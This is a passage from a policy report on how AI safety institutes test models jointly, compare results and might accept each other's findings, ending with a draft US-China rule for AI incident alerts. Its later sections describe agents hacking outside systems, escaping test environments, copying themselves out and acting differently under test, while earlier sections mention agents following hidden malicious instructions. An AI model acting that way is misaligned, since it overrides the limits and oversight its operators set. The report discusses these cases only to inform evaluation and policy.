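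National law also complicated the grading. Canadian graders noted that the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt written to test for copyright violations no longer tested for misuse there. The institutes had agreed on a category and criteria for an acceptable answer, but they still needed to settle whose law applied.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The same nine participants ran a third exercise, on AI agents, and published the results in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

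In the fraud and leaks tests, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human graders judged that one model acted safely in about 46% of cases on average, and the other in about 23%. These scores reflect both safety and skill. The Canadian team found that one model was often less able to carry out hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English, which made it seem better at resisting them. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

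The institutes also had to decide what counted as harm. For example, an agent might send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. One grader might pass this as normal medical practice and another might fail it as a leak. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing.

In the hacking tests, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks from the Cybench and InterCode benchmarks. The AI Office also enforces the EU's rules, as described in the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers started with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python code, then changed one setting at a time.

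| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Higher settings hurt one model and barely affected the other |
| One tool removed | Success rates fell slightly, and the models used many more tokens |
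| Different instructions | No significant overall effect |

The detailed analysis shows that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature, but the report's closing recommendations name Model F. An institute that copied its settings from the recommendations could handicap the wrong model.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Two institutes using the same faulty task could agree closely and both underestimate the model, so matching scores are not enough to show that a test is sound.

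### Shared methods without a shared limit

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done.

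In February 2026 the network published eight areas of agreement and five open questions. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. According to the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not agreed whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could lead to real harm. Without such an explanation, it is hard to justify treating one score as dangerous and a slightly lower score as safe.

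The network completed its first shared guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. The guide advises evaluators to use the same scoring rules for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also advises them to refine their prompts on one set of questions, report results from another, and keep full records of settings and outputs so that another institute can trace the source of a disagreement, as the three teams did in 2024.

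The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out agent tests, safeguard tests and studies of how much a model helps people, although many of its practices also apply to agents. Most thresholds for weapons and hacking depend on evidence from these tests and studies. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a particular focus for the next round of guidance.

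The exercises have therefore produced the beginnings of a shared protocol, along with common definitions of testing terms such as "elicitation" and "safeguards". After nearly two years of joint work, members had agreed on how to record a score, but they had no shared definition of a dangerous capability and no agreed threshold. This isn't a failure by the network's own standards, since the exercises were about method.

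### Two successes or six

Even with a shared protocol, institutes can get different results by chance. Suppose two institutes each give the same model ten attempts at the same simulated attack, and the first records two successes while the second records six. That difference alone would not show that either institute had made a mistake.

Fisher's exact test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If the eight successes in 20 attempts fell at random between two groups of ten, the split would be at least as uneven as two and six about 17% of the time (p ≈ 0.17). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference real, so these results are not enough evidence that the institutes disagree.

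Ten attempts each are also too few to show that the two institutes' results agree. If the true success rates under their conditions were 20% and 60%, ten attempts each would reveal the difference only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), each institute would need about 23 attempts by the usual approximation, or about 28 using Fisher's test itself. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 28 attempts would raise each institute's maximum from 1 billion tokens to 2.8 billion.

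Now suppose the institutes run more attempts and the gap remains. They compare settings and find that the first institute stopped every attempt at 30 million tokens, while the second allowed 100 million. The second institute goes back to its original six successes:

- Two finished within 30 million tokens.
- Four needed between 40 and 90 million.

With the lower limit, the second institute would also have recorded two successes. Seah and colleagues used the same kind of recount to estimate how models would have done with lower limits. The recount works only if the institute recorded how many tokens each attempt used, and it assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a lower limit.

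In the example, one institute measured what an attacker could do with 30 million tokens and the other measured what an attacker could do with 100 million, so neither made a mistake. To choose between the two results, a regulator would have to decide how much funding to assume an attacker has, which is part of defining the danger.

### Joint tests by the United States and the United Kingdom

The American and British institutes also test models together outside the network. In late 2024 they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, in areas including biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The institutes mostly ran their own tests and published the findings together. This gave the developers a broader assessment while they could still make changes, but little evidence of whether the two institutes would get the same score on the same test.

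In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the institutes released their findings four days before its planned deadline for doing so. The American institute, then called CAISI, reported results on the 32-step attack and on ExploitBench, the attack-writing test that OpenAI also ran on Astra (CAISI, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave the average for the leading American models.

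| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full 32-step attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models. On its own, the count of full attacks is weak evidence for this, since Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.06 for one success against six and p ≈ 0.02 for one against seven. The other results make the conclusion much more secure.

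But the single success crosses the minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed, so the same result can show both that a model is well behind its competitors and that it needs stronger safeguards. The institutes now share a way to measure this ability, because they described 100 million tokens as the "standard" limit for the test. They did not say what result would be unacceptable.

The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the public versions might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is less capable. The institutes also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, so a success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

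### Chinese models without Chinese institutes

The network's ten members are the United States and the nine participants in the second and third exercises. China is not a member, and the published participant lists include no Chinese institute. The network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese, and Australia ran its own Mandarin tests in the second exercise, but the graders came from members' institutes.

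The United States presents the network partly as a response to countries like China. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that American participation aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The British announcements instead describe shared measurement and trust. A Chinese institute could follow the public guide, but the American wording would make it awkward for China to join the network and for the United States to invite it.

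American testers don't need China's cooperation to examine models with open weights, and they have done so repeatedly:

- A first evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, as CAISI announced. It also listed censorship as a risk.
- In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones.
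- In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.
- Its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 covered capabilities, security and safeguards, and also drew on the developer's own results (CAISI (2026)).

Chinese rules restrict political content, so a Chinese regulator might reject the complaint about censorship. The regulator would have much less reason to dispute a hacking score if they could repeat the test.

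These comparisons also become outdated quickly. By October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American model on a private company's overall index, and DeepSeek ranked second on the same company's cybersecurity evaluation, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). The index doesn't contradict the government tests, because it measures different things, but the July result is a poor basis for judging China's newest models.

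In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a good score on a shared test would not be enough to reassure the committee. The same concern applies to any model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, wherever its developer is based.

Chinese commentators can be just as suspicious of American assessments. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The introduction to the translation called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and said it did not represent objective facts. This criticism was aimed at the think tank, not the government's tests,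 but readers who agree with it would probably distrust those tests too.

A Chinese institute could check the Kimi K3 result by repeating the 32-step attack with the same model. It would need access to the simulated computer network, the tools and the scoring rules, and the American and British institutes would have to decide whether sharing them was safe. Members of the network haven't settled even among themselves how much evaluators should reveal about tests of dangerous abilities, which was one of their five open questions in February.

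## Deciding when to accept another country's results

A Chinese institute could check the American and British result on Kimi K3 by repeating the test. But ten attempts at the 32-step attack can use a billion tokens, and a trial with human novices takes far longer. Institutes are unlikely to have the staff to repeat every test on every model, so at some point an authority has to accept a foreign result, which means acting on it without running the test again.

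### Data, assessment or decision

Suppose a foreign institute has tested the biology model from the earlier sections. Novices using the model completed 44% of a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 30% for novices using only a search engine. The institute concluded that the model was below its government's threshold of 50%, and the government allowed the release. An official at the EU's AI Office could accept the institute's data, its conclusion or the government's decision.

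The test data are the two percentages and the records behind them. To use them, she needs to share a test method with the institute, including who counts as a novice and how much time each one gets. She also needs some assurance that the laboratory's staff applied the method carefully. She doesn't have to agree with anyone about what is dangerous. If the tier that the provider filed with her office starts at 40%, she can conclude from the foreign figures that the model has reached that tier.

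Accepting the institute's assessment that the model is below the threshold also requires its threshold to match hers. A model at 44% is below a threshold of 50% but above one of 40%. She could avoid this problem by asking the foreign institute to apply her threshold instead of its own.

Accepting another country's decision to allow a model's release also requires a similar tolerance for risk. Two governments with the same threshold can still disagree about whether a filter that stops 95% of dangerous questions is good enough, or about how much risk a model's medical benefits can justify.

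| What the authority accepts | What the two sides must share | What it still does itself | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Test method and laboratory quality | Interprets the data and decides | Chemical safety tests |
| Assessment | The above, plus a threshold (or the foreign tester applies the importer's) | Decides whether to allow release | Product testing, medicines inspections, IT security certificates |
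| Release decision | The above, plus tolerance for risk | Monitors, and can stop accepting | Financial equivalence, in part |

### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

The OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals*, adopted on 12 May 1981, is binding on OECD members, which are mostly rich democracies. When a laboratory in one member country follows the common test guidelines and the principles of good laboratory practice, every other member must accept its safety test data. The rule covers only data, so each country still decides which data it requires and what they mean. Two regulators can read the same study of a pesticide, and one can ban the product while the other allows it.

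The guidelines now contain more than 160 test methods. The laboratory principles are about management more than science. Each study has a written plan and one director who is responsible for it, people outside the study check its quality, and the laboratory keeps the raw records. An AI institute could adopt nearly all of this. The testing network already advises evaluators to keep similar records in its July 2026 guide.

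In 1989 the OECD told members to set up authorities that inspect laboratories and audit studies, and members had to accept another country's data only if that country had done so, as the Government of Canada explains. The OECD also evaluates each country's monitoring programme on site, according to OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*. Countries can therefore rely on the authority that inspects foreign laboratories instead of having to trust each laboratory.

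Countries outside the OECD have been able to join its system for mutual acceptance of chemical safety tests since 1997. A country joins provisionally and becomes a full member of the system after the OECD has evaluated its monitoring programme. OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) lists seven non-OECD countries that have joined fully, including Argentina, Brazil and India. These seven and all 38 OECD members now accept one another's tests, although they have not agreed on how much risk from a chemical is too much. The OECD estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year.

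### The 1998 agreement: testing to the other side's rules

The EU and the United States tried to go further with product testing. Under their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), American laboratories could test products against European requirements, European laboratories could do the same for American requirements, and the importing side would accept the results. Each side kept its own standards, including the right to choose its level of protection and to take dangerous products off the market.

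Most of this agreement failed, even though each side only had to trust the other's testers. The table uses the account in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), updated for medicines.

| Sector | Planned trial period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
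| Electromagnetic interference | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Worked from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never came into operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, then 2 more | Defunct in 2003 |
| Medicines manufacturing | 3 years | Not in operation until 2017 |

By 2016 only two of the six sectors worked, and they covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected to cover.

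In electrical safety, fifteen European countries sent the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, lists of laboratories they had approved, largely in languages other than English. OSHA rejected several applications because they were incomplete or not in English. It also insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, although the agreement gave that job to the Europeans. The European Commission considered this a breach of the agreement.

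The medicines part, which covered factory inspections, had deeper problems. It contained two definitions of good manufacturing practice, one from each side, and a promise to return to the question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to study both EU law and each country's legislation and inspectors, and said it lacked the money. The trial period lapsed in November 2001, according to *TTIP as a platform for progress in pharma and medtech regulations* (2016). Canada evaluated the same fifteen European systems in a shorter trial period, so the complexity of Europe's systems doesn't fully explain the American failure. Correia de Brito and colleagues also blame mistrust and an unwillingness to solve problems.

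The arrangement for boats stopped working because the EU added noise and emissions requirements to its safety rules, while the American rules and the agreement covered only safety.

In 2004 the Commission concluded that agreements of this type were "not worth pursuing" unless the rules were aligned first. It had also learned that a political agreement can't guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out. The same year, the EU and the United States agreed fairly easily to recognise each other's approvals for 49 types of marine equipment, because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

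### Medicines inspections, nineteen years later

The two sides revived the medicines part in 2017, after much more joint preparation than before. They had run pilot projects on inspections for years, and the new text drew on those projects, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories to an equivalent standard. On 1 November the FDA confirmed the same for the first eight EU countries, a step that EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* called unprecedented for the agency. The FDA approved the others one or a few at a time, finishing with Slovakia on 11 July 2019. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* says the assessment of all 28 countries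 took five years.

Veterinary medicines followed. The FDA began with 16 countries in May 2023 and completed its assessments on 29 May 2026. The arrangement still excludes human vaccines and products made from blood plasma. Since October 2025, after another pilot, EU authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other parts of the world, case by case.

The two sides accept assessments of medicine factories by each other's inspectors, but each still decides for itself which medicines people may buy. Each may also inspect in the other's territory at any time. Importers can skip repeat testing only if every batch comes with a certificate from the manufacturer.

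The FDA approved only the European inspectors it had examined and left the rest for later. AI institutes could also proceed in stages, for example by accepting the British institute's hacking tests now and its biology tests after another year of joint work.

### IT security: shared criteria with a ceiling

The Common Criteria are a shared set of requirements for judging the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. One government certifies a product and the others accept the certificate. The current arrangement dates from September 2014 and replaced one from May 2000, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.

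Members wrote the definitions first, but they still limit which certificates they accept. The criteria grade the thoroughness of an evaluation from level 1 to level 7. The 2000 arrangement covered certificates up to level 4, while the 2014 one generally stops at level 2. Members accept a higher level only if the product meets a detailed specification they have agreed for its type. This is probably because a more thorough evaluation depends more on the evaluator's judgement, which is harder to trust. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities also depend heavily on the testers' skill.

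A country can accept certificates without issuing any, as Cyprus has done since August 2025 (Common Criteria's *News and Events* calls it a "certificate consuming" participant). This arrangement would suit the many governments that have no AI institute.

France and Germany have a separate agreement for quicker evaluations, in which evaluators work for a fixed amount of time. Each country keeps its own criteria under a common approach, and the two plan to stay consistent through "open discussion and debate", according to the *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement* from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Much like a token limit in an AI test, a fixed time limit makes results comparable but doesn't show what a more patient attacker could do.

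### Finance: one side decides, and can change its mind

The EU often relies on another country's financial rules and supervisors. By July 2019 it had made more than 280 equivalence decisions for over 30 countries, according to the European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019). The Commission judges a foreign system by what it achieves rather than by its wording, and examines a country more closely when its firms could threaten European stability. These decisions are "unilateral and discretionary", and the Commission may also consider unrelated policies, such as sanctions and taxation.

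After a positive finding, the European Commission keeps checking whether the foreign rules have changed and whether new risks have appeared. In July 2019 it withdrew its recognition of the rules on credit rating agencies in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because the EU had raised its standards and those rules no longer met them.

This is the closest of these precedents to accepting a foreign decision, but each finding covers only a particular activity. General acceptance of another country's product rules is much rarer. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually deep economic ties and shared institutions. Even Australia and New Zealand permanently exempt medicines, hazardous substances and road vehicles. If these two neighbours won't accept each other's decisions about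 hazardous substances, the United States and the EU are unlikely to accept each other's decisions about a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### The case for agreeing definitions first

People who want countries to agree on definitions before accepting each other's results argue that a pass would otherwise mean different things in different countries. If one country counts only attacks that a model carries out by itself, and another also counts help to human hackers, a model can pass in the first and fail in the second even if neither tester makes a mistake. Developers would then take their models to the authority with the narrowest definition. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a network of consumer groups, made a similar objection to trade agreements in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), warning that looser oversight increases the potential for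 "regulatory evasion by industry".

Developers could benefit from shopping around for a favorable result even if every authority were equally strict. If a single success crosses the threshold, a model that completes a simulated attack 20% of the time has an 11% chance of passing a ten-attempt test. If three institutes each run ten attempts and the developer submits only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 29%. If the developer must submit all thirty attempts, it falls to about 0.1%. A rule requiring developers to disclose every result would prevent this selective reporting, but a shared definition of the danger would not.

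The marine equipment agreement supports this side of the argument most clearly, because common rules came first and recognition followed with little trouble. The Common Criteria also began with shared definitions, and the boat example shows what can happen when one party's definition changes. The Commission's 2004 verdict, based on a decade of negotiations, also supports this side.

Under the 1998 agreement between the US and the EU, European laboratories had to apply American rules to products for the American market, so manufacturers gained nothing from Europe's looser requirements. The remaining risk was that a laboratory would apply those rules carelessly. Europe's agreements with Australia and New Zealand used a similar design and have worked well in five sectors, although they cover little trade. Governments can therefore accept each other's results without common rules, at least when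 they trust each other.

### The case for testing together first

The opposing argument is that officials who write definitions before they have a common test will write vague ones, such as the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully assist". Institutes that ran tests together soon found the details that mattered, such as the token limit and whose copyright law applied. On this view, governments should share tests and record what they learn, then base definitions on what they can measure.

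The chemicals system is the best support for this position. Members agreed on how to test and let each country interpret the results. They used the guidelines and laboratory principles provisionally before making acceptance compulsory in 1981, and have since amended the guidelines almost every year. The medicines inspections also support it. A treaty that left a definition unresolved did little for nineteen years, and the version that worked drew on joint pilots.

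Neither precedent shows that testing can replace definitions altogether. A chemicals guideline defines a test in detail, and the FDA compared European inspectors with a standard it already had. AI institutes have no settled standard for what makes a model dangerous. The argument for accepting another country's results is stronger for test data than for assessments.

It also assumes that working together will gradually bring the rules closer, which doesn't always happen. The Commission hoped for this in its agreements with Australia and New Zealand but didn't see it. The 1998 agreement seems to have had some effect in the United States, where agencies began to let private laboratories certify certain products, partly on the European model. But this changed who did the testing more than it changed the safety requirements.

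### Where AI differs

An AI test can become too easy within months, whereas chemical tests remain useful for years. Within half a year, the leading models went from failing the 32-step attack to usually completing it. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* observes that evaluation methods are advancing faster than the standards needed to reuse results across jurisdictions. It describes a proposal by RAND researchers for an EU task force on evaluation standards that would aim, among other things, to make results usable elsewhere.

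An agreement that is hard to amend would make this worse. TACD warned that recognition can tie the two sides' standards together and make them harder to improve. The 1998 agreement's joint committee needed unanimous consent. The OECD adopted a better arrangement in 2018, when its council let the chemicals committee amend the list of tests itself. An AI agreement could similarly put the duty to accept data in the main text and leave the tests to a technical group.

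A developer can also alter a model's safeguards, tools or weights after the test, whereas a chemical tested in London is the same substance in Paris. The batch certificate used for medicines is a useful precedent. A developer could sign a similar statement that the released model is the version the institute tested, with the same safeguards.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a foreign authority may be unable to inspect the tests. In the chemicals system, inspectors can audit a study's raw data. An institute that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen may refuse to show its questions to anyone abroad, and the NSA's threshold for hacking is secret. The British institute publishes many of its methods, but publication is not a solution for tests this dangerous. The medicines approach is more promising here than the chemicals one. An authority can examine how a foreign institute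 works, watch it run a few tests on harmless material, and then accept its results on tests whose contents the authority never sees.

That kind of trust is easiest between allies. Even so, the EU and the United States took 21 years to get from a signed agreement to full recognition of each other's inspections of human medicines. Rival governments have more reason for suspicion, because each may expect the other to hide its own models' dangerous abilities or exaggerate those of a competitor's models. They would do better to start with results that either side can check by repeating the test.

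### Openings that already exist

The most developed proposal for AI concerns the EU's AI Office and the British institute. In *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sort possible joint work by how closely the two bodies would cooperate. They suggest that the two recognise each other's evaluation results. They also recommend that the two align how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each can accept the other's measurements, while each keeps thresholds that suit its own priorities and tolerance for risk.

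This is close to the chemicals system, and it is realistic because neither government would have to give up its own judgement. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest starting with a memorandum of understanding, along with a clear agreement on who evaluates which systems and regular meetings to interpret results. The British institute would lead on new methods, and the AI Office would focus on standardising methods and using them in regulation.

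The brief says the British work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests could be valuable for compliance with the AI Act, but it also advises the two bodies to work separately when tests involve sensitive security information. These will often be the same tests, which leaves a gap where recognition would be most useful. The two bodies could still share the less sensitive parts, such as how they recruit novices and score the novices' work.

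Britain has no law on frontier models under which it could accept a European assessment, so at first European regulators would benefit most, by using British test results. *UK diplomats back closer EU AI ties, urge more European computing power* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the industry group techUK called for a UK-EU partnership on AI assurance and mutual recognition of comparable requirements. Recognizing requirements would be harder than recognizing test results while Britain has so few requirements to compare.

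The EU code already allows a modest version of the Oxford idea, since a provider can submit a foreign institute's tests to the AI Office as evidence. A memorandum could make this more predictable by listing in advance the British tests that the AI Office considers good enough.

American law allows less use of foreign results. The state clauses that accept federal rules don't cover foreign ones, but a company can use a British test in its own risk assessment for California, because the state lets it choose its methods. Congress could also create an indirect route, though it hasn't yet done so. If a federal law accepted European or British audits, and Illinois found that law at least as strict as its own, a developer might be able to satisfy Illinois with a foreign audit.

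### Questions to ask before accepting a foreign result

An official who receives a foreign result could work through these questions in order. If the answer to one of them is "no", she should usually accept less of the result, but she doesn't always need to reject it.

1. Is it clear whether the request covers the data, the assessment or the release decision? If it isn't, she should treat the result as data only.
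2. Is the released model the version that the institute tested, with the same safeguards and tools? The developer should confirm this in writing.
3. Does the test measure a danger that her own rules cover? A test of unsupervised hacking, for example, says little about how much a model helps a human hacker.
4. Do the records show the prompts, tools, token limit, number of attempts and grading method, so that another team could repeat the test?
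5. Has anyone independent of the institute checked its work, or has her own staff watched it run a test?
6. If the foreign institute reports that the model is below a threshold, does the conclusion still hold with her threshold and her baseline?
7. Has the developer disclosed every comparable test of the model, including those at other institutes?
8. Is the result recent enough? She should set an expiry date, and an earlier one if new tools could make the model more capable.
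9. If the institute has withheld part of the method, can a cleared colleague see it?
10. Can she stop accepting results quickly? Under the 1998 agreement, one side could have a disputed laboratory suspended after about 20 days, even if the other side objected.

She would also need notice of changes abroad. The 1998 agreement required each side to announce relevant new rules at least 60 days before they took effect. An AI agreement would need a similar duty for changes to a test, probably with a shorter notice period.

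### Signs that acceptance is failing

Several of these signs appeared in the older agreements years before anyone admitted that a sector had failed.

- The receiving authority repeats most of the tests anyway, or insists on its own visits, as OSHA did.
- The trial period keeps getting longer. Medical devices received two extra years and still failed.
- The agreement is formally in force but nobody uses it. The EU's agreement with Japan on electrical products was in operation on paper, yet no laboratories seem to have been approved under it.
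- One side changes its rules and nobody updates the agreement.
- Developers increasingly choose the same institute, and models tested there pass more often than similar models tested elsewhere.
- A model that passed abroad causes an incident of the kind the test was supposed to predict.
- Nearly every model gets the same score, so the test no longer separates safer models from more dangerous ones.
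- The authorities stop publishing how often they accept, question or reject each other's results. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that such reporting was rare or non-existent for product agreements, which makes it hard to tell a working agreement from one that exists only on paper.

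## A first set of shared thresholds between the United States and China

Most of the older agreements were between governments that broadly trusted each other. The United States and China don't, but in September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Officials on each side will need to know roughly what the other counts as an incident, but the public statements still hadn't defined one by mid-November.

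### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

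On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week.

The two sides announced the result in separate statements. The table draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and a comparison in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

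| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected to discuss it | Not in the public summary |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report uses "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only in wording, since American agencies already use "SI" for existing models. But if an American official took the term to mean only the most advanced systems, she might not report an accident involving a cheap, simple agent, even if it did serious damage in China.

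On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes found that public materials still did not name the channel's staff, define a reportable incident, or describe what either side should do after an alert.

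Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November round was held separately or what it achieved. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

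### Four ways to set off an alert

The channel matters most when an accident looks like an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that rivals could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. But a direct line only helps if someone answers it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

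Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. The two sides could classify incidents by the harm done, what a model did, what it can do, or each government's judgement.

**Harm done.** A government would send an alert after an AI system had contributed to, say, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Thresholds like these, taken from California's law, would probably be the easiest to negotiate, because both governments already count deaths and costs after other disasters. The alert would also reveal little, since a disaster on that scale is hard to hide. But investigators may need weeks to add up the cost of an attack and longer to establish that a model was involved, and by then the other side may already have retaliated.

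The trigger for a warning could be model behaviour, such as an agent breaking out of a test or copying itself to an outside server. The warning could then go out within hours, before anyone is hurt. But the sender has to admit that a company's controls failed, and may reveal something about how the model got out. The approach fails if the company doesn't notice the event or doesn't report it.

A government could send an alert when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the threshold had been one full success on the 32-step hacking test, the United States would have sent two alerts in April 2026, for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and China would have had to send one in July for Kimi K3.

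Alerts about unreleased models give the earliest warning but reveal the most. They would show a rival how far ahead a company is, and the rival might take them as a boast or a threat. Chance could also damage trust. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, as its one success in ten attempts suggests, it has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. A Chinese laboratory could run the test honestly, find nothing to report, and then appear to have hidden a success when American testers got one.

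The governments could promise to alert each other whenever either judges an incident serious. Neither would have to reveal its thresholds, and officials could respond to events that nobody listed in advance. Unless the two sides have agreed on criteria in private, this is how the channel would work now. But if Beijing received no alert during a strange attack, it couldn't tell whether Washington knew of no accident, considered the accident minor, or ordered the attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for an alert, either side could misread a technical event as an attack.

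The options lead to different results for the same events. The first two rows describe real incidents from the summer of 2026, and the others are hypothetical.

| Event | Harm | Behaviour | Capability | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 OpenAI agents hack the platform Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Only if an earlier test had shown the ability | Uncertain |
| An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian health statistics service, with no sign that it saw patient records | No | Yes | Only if an earlier test had shown the ability | Probably not |
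| Criminals direct a model through an attack that costs $2 billion | Yes | No | Only if an earlier test had shown the ability | Probably |
| An unreleased model breaks into a simulated network and stays inside the test | No | No | Yes | Uncertain |

Behaviour is the best basis for a first rule. Such a rule would have applied to both real incidents, and it wouldn't require either government to report how capable its companies' unreleased models are. The governments could add harm as a second trigger to cover disasters that people cause with AI.

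### A draft rule and a runaway agent

A rule based on behaviour could be short:

> Each government will alert the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent run from its territory has entered someone else's computer system without its operator's instruction, if that system is in the other country or the agent is still active.

Both countries already have documents describing this kind of event. The American guidance on an "SI control incident" covers agents that take significant uninstructed actions, and China's state framework cites models that broke out of test environments into real systems.

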